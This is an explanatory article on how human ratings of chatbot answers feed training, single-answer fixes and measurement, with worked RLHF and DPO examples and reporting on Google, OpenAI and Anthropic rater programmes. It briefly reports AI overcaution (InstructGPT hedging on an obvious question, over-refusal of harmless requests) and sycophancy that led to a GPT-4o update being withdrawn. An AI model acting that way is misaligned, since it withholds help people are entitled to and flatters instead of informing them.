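# Human ratings as training data and as corrections to single answers: what each does for the accuracy of generative AI

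## What are the two uses of a human rating?

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images or other material on request. The most familiar are chatbots such as ChatGPT, which answer questions in ordinary language. Some of their answers are false. The companies that make these systems collect people's judgements of the answers, partly to improve the answers. Each judgement is called a rating, and the person who gives it is a rater.

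A rating can make a model more accurate in two ways. In training, the company combines it with many other ratings and uses them to train the next version of the model, which changes how the model answers questions in general. In a single-answer correction, somebody treats the rating as a report of a fault and fixes the one answer that the rater judged. Companies also use ratings for measurement, in which the rating only contributes to a score. They often describe their raters' work this way, so it helps to distinguish measurement from attempts to repair the model.

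### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, writes an answer one token at a time. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) describes the steps. The program uses the question and the text it has written so far to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then either picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to these probabilities. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process until it reaches a marker that ends the answer. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. Near zero, the program always picks the most probable token, and higher values give more varied text.

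The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that training adjusts. OpenAI's GPT-3, an early large model, has 175 billion of them. Most of the training consists of predicting the next word across a huge collection of text, which favours plausible continuations. These are often true, but the model does not retrieve verified facts, as *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains to life scientists. Many chatbots can now search for documents and add them to the question, but the model still composes its answer the same way.

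An example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) can help illustrate the possible uses of a rating. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a freely available Chinese model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and requested a date only if the model knew it. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

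The likely explanation is that the parameters spread the probability over many dates, and each attempt drew a new one. A rater who sees "15 June" is therefore seeing only one of the possible answers. If someone only crosses out 15 June, the next person to ask may well get 1 January.

### Kinds of rating and rater

Much of the research on training uses comparisons, in which a rater reads several answers to the same question and picks the best. Raters usually compare two answers at a time, although *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023) describes teams that showed them four or even nine. Other raters give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a score on a scale, or a mark of true or false. Raters may judge the whole answer or a single passage in it.

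People can also write comments or rewrite the answer. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) separates evaluative feedback, which assesses quality, from corrective feedback, which supplies an edit or a fix. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that corrective feedback demands more of the person, who has to work out what the better answer would have been. The difference matters a lot for facts. If a chatbot gives Kalai's birthday as 15 June, marking the answer "wrong" rules out that date but leaves 364 others. Anyone who wants the chatbot to give the correct date must get it from somewhere else.

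Most ratings express a preference rather than a judgment of whether the answer is true. In the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes people's preferences as a proxy, which developers use because they cannot write down a formula for a good answer. According to the accompanying *Lecture 8*, a single preference mixes honesty with helpfulness, tone, format, length and taste. A thumbs-down on the birthday answer might mean that the date was wrong or that the reply was curt. A rating measures accuracy directly only if the rater has checked the answer and marks it true or false.

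Raters are paid contractors, experts or ordinary users. Contractors can work through comparisons all day, but users of a deployed product rarely will. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that free-form language comes more naturally to these users. Developers can infer feedback from remarks such as "no, that's not his birthday". *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* observes that some people become raters without knowing it, such as social media users whose posts and reactions researchers collect.

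### One wrong birthday, followed three ways

Suppose a chatbot gives 15 June as Kalai's birthday and a rater marks the answer wrong. What happens next depends on where the company sends that rating.

In the training use, developers combine the mark with many thousands of others about different people, subjects and kinds of request. They commonly use the collection to build a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a new answer, and then adjust the chatbot's parameters to favour answers that the reward model scores highly (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). The mark on Kalai's birthday has a tiny effect on the result. Together with marks on other invented dates, it may make the next version more likely to reply "I don't know" about people who seldom appear in its training text. The next version may also still answer 15 June or give a different wrong date, and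 nobody in the process has to enter the right one.

In a single-answer correction, the same mark goes to a person, or to a procedure that a person has set up, to fix that one answer. The company can block the answer with a filter outside the model, supply the right date whenever a related question arrives, or make a small edit to the parameters that hold the association. To supply the date, somebody has to find out what it is. Blocking the answer doesn't require that, but it leaves the user with no date. Each method is meant to change only the answer about Kalai's birthday.

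In the measurement use, the mark becomes part of a count. If raters check 1,000 answers and mark 80 of them wrong, the system has an error rate of 8 per cent on that set, and the answer about Kalai's birthday is one of the 80. Developers can compare this rate with another version's and release whichever version does better. Google says it uses the responses of its search raters in this way, to evaluate changes to the search engine, and that they do not directly affect the ranking of results. A score does not show how to correct the birthday answer, but scores do affect later models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers in effect optimise for them when they select data, designs and training methods.

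| | Training use | Single-answer correction | Measurement use |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The parameters, and so the model's answers in general | One answer or one fact | A score |
| Who benefits | Potentially everyone who uses the next version | The people who ask that question, and Kalai himself | The developers; users benefit only if the developers act on the score |
| How soon | When the company releases the newly trained version | As soon as somebody makes the fix | The score is available at once; any change in answers waits for a later decision |
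| Is the rated answer sure to change? | No | Yes, if the fix works, at least for the question as the rater saw it | No |

A company can use the same mark to count the error and block the date that same day, and can keep the record for the next round of training. It can also do only one of these things, or none, and the rater usually can't tell which.

### What factual reliability consists of

Factual reliability is how rarely a system states something false, across all the questions people ask it and all the ways they ask them. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Kalai and colleagues caution that this only loosely resembles hallucination in human perception, and they use the word to mean a plausible falsehood stated with confidence. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) draws on an older distinction between factuality errors, which conflict with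 what people can verify about the world, and faithfulness errors, which depart from a document or instruction that the user supplied. A wrong birthday is a factuality error, while a summary that misreports the user's contract is a faithfulness error, which a rater could catch by checking the summary against the contract alone.

The most obvious component of factual reliability is the share of answers that are false. It is tempting to read this off from the share that are right, but a model can also abstain, which means giving an answer such as "I don't know". For a question with one right answer there are then three possible outcomes, and their shares add up to 100 per cent:

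right answers + false answers + abstentions = 100%

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the point with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, gave the right answer 24 per cent of the time, gave a false one 75 per cent of the time, and abstained on 1 per cent of questions. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22 per cent, wrong on 26 per cent, and abstained on 52 per cent. Counting only right answers would put o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many false answers.

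Willingness to abstain is therefore a separate component, and more of it is not always better. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, but it would be useless. OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. A model should abstain only on the questions it would otherwise get wrong. The chatbot that produced three birthdays for Kalai had explicit permission to withhold a date but gave one every time.

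The remaining component is consistency across wordings. A user may ask when somebody was born, what their birthday is, or whether they were born in June, and a model can get one of these right and another wrong. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) focuses on cases where the model answers the original question correctly but gets a rewording with the same meaning wrong. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of this inconsistency, using a set of equivalent wordings for each question. The measure, called the reliability gap, is the difference between the share of questions the model gets right on at least one wording and the share it gets right on every wording. An average over all questions can hide this gap, because a new wording turns some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, so the total hardly changes.

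A model can be consistent without being accurate. If it wrongly gave 15 June as Kalai's birthday to everyone who asked, in any wording, it would pass checks that look for disagreement between its answers, a weakness that *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes. A steady error still has an advantage over an erratic one, because people can find it and plan around it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks as well as answering questions. It argues that an average success rate cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random just as often. A steady error about the birthday is probably also easier to correct, since the person making the fix knows which statement to remove.

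### One answer and an error rate

Suppose a chatbot receives a million questions in a day and answers 10 per cent of them falsely, giving 100,000 false answers. If one of those answers is about Kalai's birthday and somebody corrects it, 99,999 remain, and the error rate is still practically 10 per cent. But that correction may be all that matters to Kalai and to the person who asked.

Suppose the company trains a new version and the error rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent. On the same million questions, the new version gives 50,000 fewer false answers, more than anyone could plausibly have corrected by hand in a day. But the wrong birthday may be among the 50,000 that remain. Some of those may even be new errors on questions the old version answered correctly, because the drop of 50,000 is the number of errors fixed minus the number introduced. If someone complains about a false statement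 and is told that the model now makes half as many errors, they still don't know whether that statement is gone.

Correcting a single answer does more for overall accuracy when many people ask the same question. If one question made up 1 per cent of the day's traffic and the chatbot always got it wrong, fixing that answer would lower the overall error rate from 10 to 9 per cent. Correcting a private individual's birthday would barely change the rate, because hardly anyone asks for it.

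Each achievement therefore needs its own test. To check a correction, a tester asks about the same fact several times, in different wordings, and then asks about neighbouring facts to see that they have not changed. To check a claim about the error rate, a tester draws a fresh sample from the whole range of questions people ask the system and counts the false answers. The sample would probably not include Kalai's birthday, and it should preferably exclude questions used in training.

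## What do AI companies do with the ratings they collect?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both say that human reviewers help them improve their models. Google, which makes Gemini, has described its raters' work as measurement, but other evidence suggests that this description is incomplete, at least for its search engine. None of the three appears to have published a full account of what it does with ratings for its current chatbots, from collection to the finished model. Outsiders rely on short statements, help pages, leaked instructions, contractors' recollections and one court case.

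### Google's statements about its raters

In December 2024 Google said that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms", but that in aggregate they help it measure how well its systems work. It added that its raters work on many products and give feedback on style and format as well as content. Engadget published the full statement in *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*.

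Google made nearly the same statement to the Guardian in September 2025, but this time it said that ratings do not directly affect its "algorithms or models". The words "or models" matter because a reader could take "algorithms" to mean the procedures that rank search results, whereas Gemini is a model. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, whom the newspaper had interviewed, reposted its article in full in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025).

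The newspaper spoke to ten current and former raters at GlobalLogic, a contractor owned by the Japanese company Hitachi. They rated answers from Gemini and from AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. In a typical task, one rater said, she saw a question with two sample answers, chose the one that better followed Google's guidelines, and rated it for any violations. She also rated answers for factuality (whether they were true) and groundedness (whether they cited accurate sources). Other raters then judged the same answers, and those who disagreed met to settle the difference. In practice, she said, the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing the score. Casilli told the newspaper that this kind of joint work can improve accuracy but that confident or motivated people may sway the result.

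These comparisons would work equally well for training a reward model or for measuring one version of Gemini against another, so they don't show how Google used them.

Some raters also wrote material themselves. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer who joined GlobalLogic in autumn 2024, had less than a week's training in how to edit and rate answers. She said she was soon entering information into the model as well, including details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer, although she wasn't an expert on the subject. Measurement seems a less natural explanation for this work, since scoring an answer doesn't require anyone to write a better one, but it is still possible because developers can compare a model's answers with reference answers that people have written. Her text could also have become training material, or content that the product retrieved when somebody asked about the disease. A contractor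 entering the text would probably see little difference between these uses. One of her colleagues said the raters had no idea where their work went or how Google used it.

Google itself has described using human reviews for training. In 2023, it said on its help pages for Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, that human review was necessary to improve the model. Reviewers assessed whether answers were inaccurate, harmful or low-quality and suggested better ones, which went into a dataset for training Google's models. Those reviewers may not have been the "quality raters" of the later statements, and Google may have changed its methods since. Still, the help pages seem to describe more than measurement.

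### The evidence from the search antitrust case

The clearest evidence that Google uses ratings for training concerns its search engine. The US Department of Justice sued the company in 2020 over its dominance of online search, and Judge Amit Mehta issued his opinion on remedies in September 2025. According to the opinion, RankEmbed and its successor RankEmbedBERT, two AI models that help to order search results, rely mainly on records of users' searches and on the same human raters' scores that Google uses to measure the quality of its results.

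So Google has used one set of ratings for both purposes. The opinion came out nine days before the Guardian published Google's statement that ratings do not directly affect its algorithms or models.

The opinion shows that a company can truthfully say it uses ratings for measurement while also training on them. It doesn't show that Google trained Gemini on the scores its raters gave to Gemini, because a ranking model orders web pages and does not write answers.

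### What "directly" might mean

Both of Google's statements contain the word "directly", and the accounts may be compatible if Google means it narrowly. Suppose a search rater gives a low score to a page about pruning roses. In the narrow sense, Google's statements mean only that this score does not lower that page in the results. Google could still use the score, along with many thousands of others, to train a ranking model that orders pages differently for everyone, and it might call that effect indirect. Its statements would then rule out using ratings to correct single answers but leave open whether it uses them for training.

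On a broader reading, Google is saying that it never trains on ratings, and that they affect its products only when managers use the scores to decide what to release. This reading fits the statements' emphasis on measuring how well systems work, but it conflicts with the court's account of the ranking models.

The narrow reading seems more likely for search, because only that reading agrees with the opinion. For Gemini, it is unclear which reading is right. Google may also distinguish ratings from the answers that contractors such as Jackson-Artis edited, in which case a statement about "ratings" would not cover her edits.

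Google does correct single answers, but not always because of ratings. Soon after AI Overviews launched in May 2024, one summary suggested putting glue on pizza to make the cheese stick, and another suggested eating rocks. Users ridiculed these answers in public, and Google removed them by hand. A GlobalLogic rater told the Guardian that he and his colleagues weren't very surprised, because they had already seen plenty of strange output from the models.

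### Raters who lack the expertise

However Google uses a rating, it relies on the rater being able to judge the answer. Until December 2024, GlobalLogic's Gemini raters were supposed, under their guidelines, to skip tasks for which they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Google then reversed the rule, according to internal guidance obtained by the news site TechCrunch. When a prompt needed specialised knowledge, raters were now to rate the parts they understood and add a note saying that they did not know the field. According to Engadget, they could still skip a task only if the prompt or answer was missing much of its information, or if it contained harmful content that they needed to sign a consent form to assess. One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass the task to somebody better qualified.

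Google replied that the change need not affect Gemini's accuracy, because it was asking people to rate only what they understood. A rater who knows no medicine can still report that an answer about chemotherapy has a broken table. Google also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a test it had released that week, which checks whether a model's answers match the material it receives. The test mostly detects faithfulness errors, so it offers little protection against false statements about the world when the source document is wrong or missing.

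Google's reply is reasonable if the raters' notes stay attached to their scores and the people who use the scores consider the notes. If developers pool the scores without the notes, a false but neatly formatted answer could earn a high mark from someone who judged only its format. Some evidence also suggests that raters had to judge more than format. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* lists truthfulness among what contractors assessed. One rater told the Guardian in 2025 that he had recently had to check the accuracy of answers in astrophysics and mathematics, although he had "no knowledge" of either.

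Time pressure makes this worse. Another rater said her time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15, and in that time she had to read, fact-check and rate an answer of about 500 words. An expert might manage that, but someone new to the subject would hardly have time to find and read the relevant sources.

### The contractors who score ChatGPT's answers

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media obtained internal documents about an OpenAI programme called Project Lily. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that hundreds of contractors read real conversations between users and ChatGPT and judge possible replies.

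A contractor first picks a task from a dashboard and reads what the user wrote. The dashboard hides the username but sometimes shows a summary of the user's earlier use of the chatbot, which may include where they live. The contractor summarises what the user wants, then rates and critiques a set of replies from ChatGPT. *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, an article on the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, reports that there are four replies. For these, the contractor has to note at least three points that match or depart from the behaviour OpenAI wants. Each reply gets a score from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve).

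Many of the criteria concern tone and style. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, they include fewer emojis, more restrained language and less sycophancy. Sycophancy had led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Contractors also mark down replies in which ChatGPT claims to have lived a human life, such as by beginning a sentence with "as a chef".

The sources differ on how much accuracy counts. One instruction guide that Cox saw describes an excellent response as accurate, helpful, clear and suitably warm. But Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* says that the project does not grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, and infers that other teams probably grade it. Punto Informatico reports extra attention to medical, legal and financial answers that give no sources. These accounts could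 all be true if the guide asks for accuracy but the contractors aren't expected to research each claim. In that case, a score of 7 would mean that a reply read well and contained no error the contractor noticed, so a reply with an invented but plausible birthday could easily get one.

One contractor in North America who works on ChatGPT said the work pays more than $50 an hour. GlobalLogic's rates for Google's raters started at $16 for generalists and $21 for "super raters", many of whom had teaching experience or advanced degrees. Like Google's raters, the better-paid ChatGPT contractor complained that the guidelines change often and have at times contradicted one another.

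A second article, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), raises doubts about whether the ratings always come from people. OpenAI's projects can include more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document. Their employers forbid them to use AI for the work and assign other contractors to look for signs of it, such as repetitive wording or suspiciously fast completion. Two contractors said that people had lost their jobs for breaking the rule, and Mercor, a company that supplies some of these workers, confirmed that it removes anyone it catches. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to sometimes choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst, but doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters. A handful of interviews cannot show how common either practice is.

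### What the companies confirmed

OpenAI did not dispute that contractors read users' conversations. It told 404 Media that it first passes them through a program called Privacy Filter to remove personal details, and acknowledged that the filter can miss some. After the first article appeared, it pointed to a page on its website that says people may review content to "improve model performance". Tom's Hardware found that this notice was at least two years old.

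Anthropic confirmed that it too uses human review to improve its models. Google tells Gemini users in its privacy information that people may review some saved chats.

"Improve," however, could refer to training or to measurement. Project Lily's format would suit training well because four replies with four different scores yield six pairwise comparisons, and the written critiques could guide people who draft better replies. Cox describes the contractors as training ChatGPT, but The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT* points out that the leaked material does not identify the model they are helping to train. None of the published details shows what happens to a score after the contractor submits it.

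### What happens to a user's thumbs-down

Ordinary users also supply ratings, which are subject to different rules from their conversations. OpenAI has a setting that allows it to use conversations to improve its models. According to IBTimes Australia, this is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro versions of ChatGPT and off by default for business and education accounts. Users can switch it off, but earlier conversations remain eligible for review.

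Rating an answer can override a user's choice to opt out of training. According to OpenAI's help pages in 2025, the company might train on an entire conversation if a user who had opted out rated an answer in it. Anthropic had a similar policy, according to its privacy pages that year. It stored the whole related conversation when a user gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and might use it for research or to train models.

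News outlets disagree about Anthropic's rule for conversations that nobody has rated. IBTimes Australia reports that human review covers only users who have opted in, while Punto Informatico says it covers everyone who has not opted out. The outlets may differ on whether accepting a switch that is already on counts as opting in.

Both companies may train on a user's thumbs-down to a false birthday, but their policies don't commit them to looking up the right date or changing the answer. Anyone who wants OpenAI to correct a false statement about them has to make a separate request.

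### What outsiders cannot verify

A user cannot find out what a company did with a rating by asking the question again. Suppose a user rates a chatbot's answer that gave a wrong birthday, and a month later the chatbot replies that it doesn't know. The company may have trained on the rating, blocked the date or released a new version for unrelated reasons, or the chatbot may have produced a different answer by chance. The company may also have trained on the rating even if the chatbot still gives the wrong date.

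The contractors can't say for certain what the companies do with the ratings either. They know what they clicked and wrote, and what their instructions asked for, but the AI companies make the decisions about training internally. An outsider would need the companies' records of which ratings entered which training run, how much weight they carried, and which answers staff corrected separately. In the search case, even a general description of such data became public only through a federal lawsuit, and no court has yet made one public for the ratings of Gemini, ChatGPT or Claude.

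## How does a rating change a model?

Published descriptions of training on ratings mostly start from InstructGPT, a group of OpenAI models presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written, then fitted a reward model to people's comparisons of answers, and finally used reinforcement learning to make answers that the reward model scored highly more probable. Lambert still treats this as the standard method for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although developers now combine it with other kinds of training.

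### Answers that people write

A model that has only learned to predict text doesn't reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly names George W. Bush, but then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a deadline in a gambling law.

Developers fine-tune such a model to answer questions by showing it prompts (the texts that users submit) together with good answers. They adjust the parameters so that each token of the good answer becomes more probable after the tokens before it. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to produce the human data for InstructGPT, and this first step used about 13,000 prompts.

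Fine-tuning on these written answers produces the model that the ratings later adjust. The answers can also contain facts that the model lacks. If a contractor writes Adam Kalai's true birthday, the model becomes more likely to give that date when somebody asks for it. But fine-tuning is a poor way to add facts. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reports that a model learned answers containing new facts much more slowly than answers consistent with its existing knowledge. The new facts also reduced its accuracy on other questions, mostly late in training, after the model had learned them. Stopping early avoided this harm, but by then the model had learned only a small fraction of the new facts.

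### From comparisons to a reward model

In the second step, OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each showing which of two answers the contractor preferred. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, so developers have to turn these preferences into numbers.

They usually do this with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that links the scores of two answers to the chance that a person prefers one of them:

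P(A preferred to B) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1.0 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2.0 gives it 88%.

The reward model is a language model altered to output a single score for a prompt and an answer instead of more text. Developers train it on pairs of answers from which raters chose one. For each pair, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. Suppose the reward model scores Kalai's true birthday 1.0 above 15 June. If the rater chose the true date, the error is 0.31, and if the rater chose 15 June, it is 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the average error over all pairs. If 27% of raters chose the false date, a gap of 1.0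 fits best, because the reward model's probabilities then match the raters' choices, including their mistakes.

Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) point out in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a question doesn't change the predictions of which answer a rater will prefer. Only the differences between the scores matter, which is a weakness for factual questions. If a rater has to choose between 15 June and 3 July and both dates are false, the comparison doesn't show that both are false. If "I don't know" is among the answers, the rater can rank it above both.

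An outcome reward model avoids this problem. It learns from single answers that somebody or something has marked right or wrong, and predicts the probability that a new answer is right. If a rater marks a birthday right or wrong, this kind of model would suit that mark better than one trained on comparisons. According to Lambert, however, outcome reward models are niche, and developers use them mainly for reasoning-heavy tasks.

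In OpenAI's tests, reward models correctly predicted people's choices 72.4% of the time for raters whose comparisons they had learned from and 69.6% of the time for raters left out of the training. Both figures are close to the rate at which raters agreed with one another, about 73%. But they measure how well the models predicted people's preferences, not whether the preferred answers were true. OpenAI put helpfulness to the user first when it collected the training data, and asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

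### Reinforcement learning and its penalty

In the third step, the chatbot writes an answer to a prompt and the reward model scores it. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable, and the process repeats with new prompts and answers. InstructGPT's training used about 31,000 prompts in this step. Nobody rated the answers, so human ratings affected this step only through the reward model.

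That makes errors in the reward model dangerous. Its scores are reasonably accurate for answers like those the raters compared, but a chatbot trained only to raise its score can move away from such answers. It may also end up giving the same few high-scoring answers over and over. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give these as the two reasons for adding a penalty. Training then tries to maximise

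average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The first step produces the starting model. The distance, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers. β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β allows the model to change more.

This trade-off has an exact best solution for each question:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

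The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Each answer's new probability is its old probability times its factor, divided by the total of these products so that the new probabilities add up to 100%.

Some developers use the reward model in a simpler way, called rejection sampling. The chatbot writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developers fine-tune the chatbot on the highest-scoring ones. Lambert describes the method as common but poorly documented.

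### The birthday example in numbers

Suppose a chatbot asked for Kalai's birthday gives the right date 20% of the time, gives a wrong date 50% of the time, and says "I don't know" the remaining 30%. The reward model scores the right date +1, "I don't know" 0, and any wrong date −1. By the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores fit raters who prefer the right date to a wrong one 88% of the time. The same raters would prefer the right date to "I don't know" 73% of the time, and "I don't know" to a wrong date 73% of the time.

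With β at 1, the right date's factor is e, or about 2.72, which raises 0.20 to 0.544. A wrong date's factor is 1/e, which lowers 0.50 to 0.184, and the abstention stays at 0.30. Dividing each result by the total, 1.028, gives about 53% for the right date, 18% for a wrong one and 29% for an abstention.

| | Right date | Wrong date | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 50% | 30% |
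| Rewards +1, −1, 0; β = 1 | 53% | 18% | 29% |
| Rewards +1, −1, 0; β = 0.5 | 80% | 4% | 16% |
| Rewards +1, +1, 0; β = 1 | 25% | 62% | 14% |

(The last row adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

Halving β to 0.5 squares each factor, which cuts the wrong dates to about 4%. They never disappear, because the formula multiplies their old probability by a small positive number.

The best solution includes answers with a negative reward because of the penalty. With β at 1, a model that always gave the right date would receive a reward of 1 but have a penalty of 1.61, for a total of −0.61. Leaving the model unchanged would avoid the penalty but give a total of −0.30. The mixture in the second row has an average reward of 0.35 and a penalty of 0.32, for a total of 0.03, which is higher than that of any other mixture.

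The result also depends heavily on what the model could already do. Suppose the right date started at 0.1% and wrong dates at 69.9%, which is probably more realistic for someone who seldom appears in the training text. With the first set of rewards and β at 1, the right date would rise only to about 0.5%, while wrong dates would fall to 46% and abstentions would rise from 30% to 54%. Ratings can shift a model toward the better answers among those it might already give, but they add very little when the right answer was very unlikely to begin with.

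Real training only approximates these figures, because the formula treats each question separately, while a model uses the same parameters for all of them. Developers also stop training long before it reaches an exact optimum.

### When raters cannot tell right from wrong

The calculation so far assumes that raters usually recognise the right date. Most people don't know Kalai's birthday, and a rater with a few minutes per task may not look it up. Suppose raters prefer a definite date to "I don't know" but can't tell a true date from a false one. The reward model then learns to score any date at +1 and "I don't know" at 0.

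When β is 1, training raises the probability of the wrong answer from 50% to about 62%, as the last row of the table shows. The probability of the right date also rises, from 20% to 25%, because training multiplies both by the same factor. The chatbot now gives a date 86% of the time instead of 70%, but the share of those dates that are wrong stays at about 71%.

A weaker penalty makes this worse. With β at 0.5, wrong dates would reach about 68% and abstentions would fall to 5%. This setting adds to false answers here, although it nearly removed them when the raters were well informed. Experiments are needed to find how often each case occurs in practice, since the formula works the same way whether or not the rewards are reliable.

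### Training without a separate reward model

Fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation and is often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues developed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips both steps and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

Their method runs the formula for the best solution backwards. If the new probability depends on the old one and the reward, then the reward can be worked out from the two probabilities:

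reward = β × log(new probability / old probability) + a constant for the question

In the second row of the table, for example, the logarithm is 0.97 for the right date, −1.03 for a wrong one and −0.03 for an abstention. These are the original rewards of +1, −1 and 0, each lowered by 0.03. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards, so subtracting the same amount from each doesn't change the result. Developers can therefore put the chatbot's own probabilities into the formula in place of a reward model's scores, and train the chatbot directly to predict which answer the rater chose.

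Each update makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected answer less probable. Updates have the most effect on pairs that the model still orders wrongly. At the start of training, the model's probabilities have not yet changed, so every pair has the same weight.

DPO rewards only the change in the gap between the two answers, so training can make the right answer less likely. Suppose the right date starts at 20% and the false date, 15 June, at 50%, and training lowers them to 15% and 10%. The error on that pair has fallen because the probability of 15 June shrank by a larger factor, yet the chatbot now gives the right date less often. The lost probability has moved to other answers, which may include other false dates. Lambert calls this preference displacement and reports that in DPO the probabilities of both answers often fall. Researchers don't know how much this matters in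 practice.

Several comparisons have found DPO slightly less effective than reinforcement learning, according to Lambert, but many developers use it because it is simpler. Most preferences in public DPO datasets now come from AI models rather than people. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models released in 2025, the developers took the preferred answers from a large model and the rejected ones from a much smaller model, so nobody had to judge individual answers.

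### Questions that nobody rated

Raters see only a tiny share of the questions that users will ask, so training on their ratings is worthwhile only if the effects carry over to other questions. In RLHF, they carry over because the reward model scores answers to prompts that no rater has seen, and because each change to the chatbot's parameters also affects its answers to other questions. In standard DPO, they carry over only through the parameter changes.

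*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a formula from Ren and Sutherland for this second effect. It estimates how one small training step on question A changes the probabilities of the answers to question B. Roughly, the change is a product of four things:

- the size of the training step;
- how far the model's answer to A was from the one it should learn;
- how strongly the parameters that matter for A also matter for B;
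- the model's current probabilities for the answers to B.

A training step on "When was Adam Kalai born?" should therefore have a large effect on "What is Kalai's birthday?", a smaller one on questions about other researchers' birthdays, and almost none on a soup recipe. The formula is only an approximation for small steps, and the researchers apply it only to the first token of an answer.

A chatbot that has learned to refuse harmful requests may also refuse harmless ones that resemble them, a problem called over-refusal. Similarly, training a chatbot to say "I don't know" when asked for Kalai's birthday could make it say the same about Einstein's, which it almost certainly knows, unless other examples show that it should answer.

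The model's answers about obscure people seem to depend on the examples of obscure people in its training data. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) hypothesizes that when a model can't learn the right answers to unfamiliar questions, it learns the kind of answer that usually goes with them. It learns to guess a plausible date if the training answers to those questions are all dates, and to abstain if they are "I don't know". In the researchers' experiments, answers moved towards the usual kind as questions became less familiar. The work concerns fine-tuning on given answers, but rewards for abstaining on unfamiliar questions could plausibly have a similar effect.

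Ratings changed InstructGPT's behaviour well beyond the rated material. More than 96% of its training data was in English, yet it could follow instructions in French and answer questions about computer code, though it often replied in English to prompts in other languages. It also hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved. OpenAI's researchers suspected that this came from their instructions to raters to reward humility about what one knows. The raters may have favoured cautious answers in general, and the reward model would then have learned to score caution highly even where the answer was obvious.

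Other behaviors did not carry over. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories instead of rejecting the premise. The researchers thought that the training prompts contained too few false premises for the model to learn to handle them.

### Why nobody can trace one rating to one answer

A user who gives a thumbs-down to the answer "15 June" is very unlikely to find any trace of that rating in the next version of the model. This is an inference from how the training works rather than a measured result.

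InstructGPT's 33,000 ranked prompts yielded at least six pairs of answers each, or about 200,000 in all, so each pair had only a small influence on the average error. The reward model combined what it learned from each pair with what it learned from all the others. Reinforcement learning then used a separate set of prompts, which might not have included the rated question. Every later training step also changed parameters that the answer to that question depends on, for reasons unrelated to Kalai.

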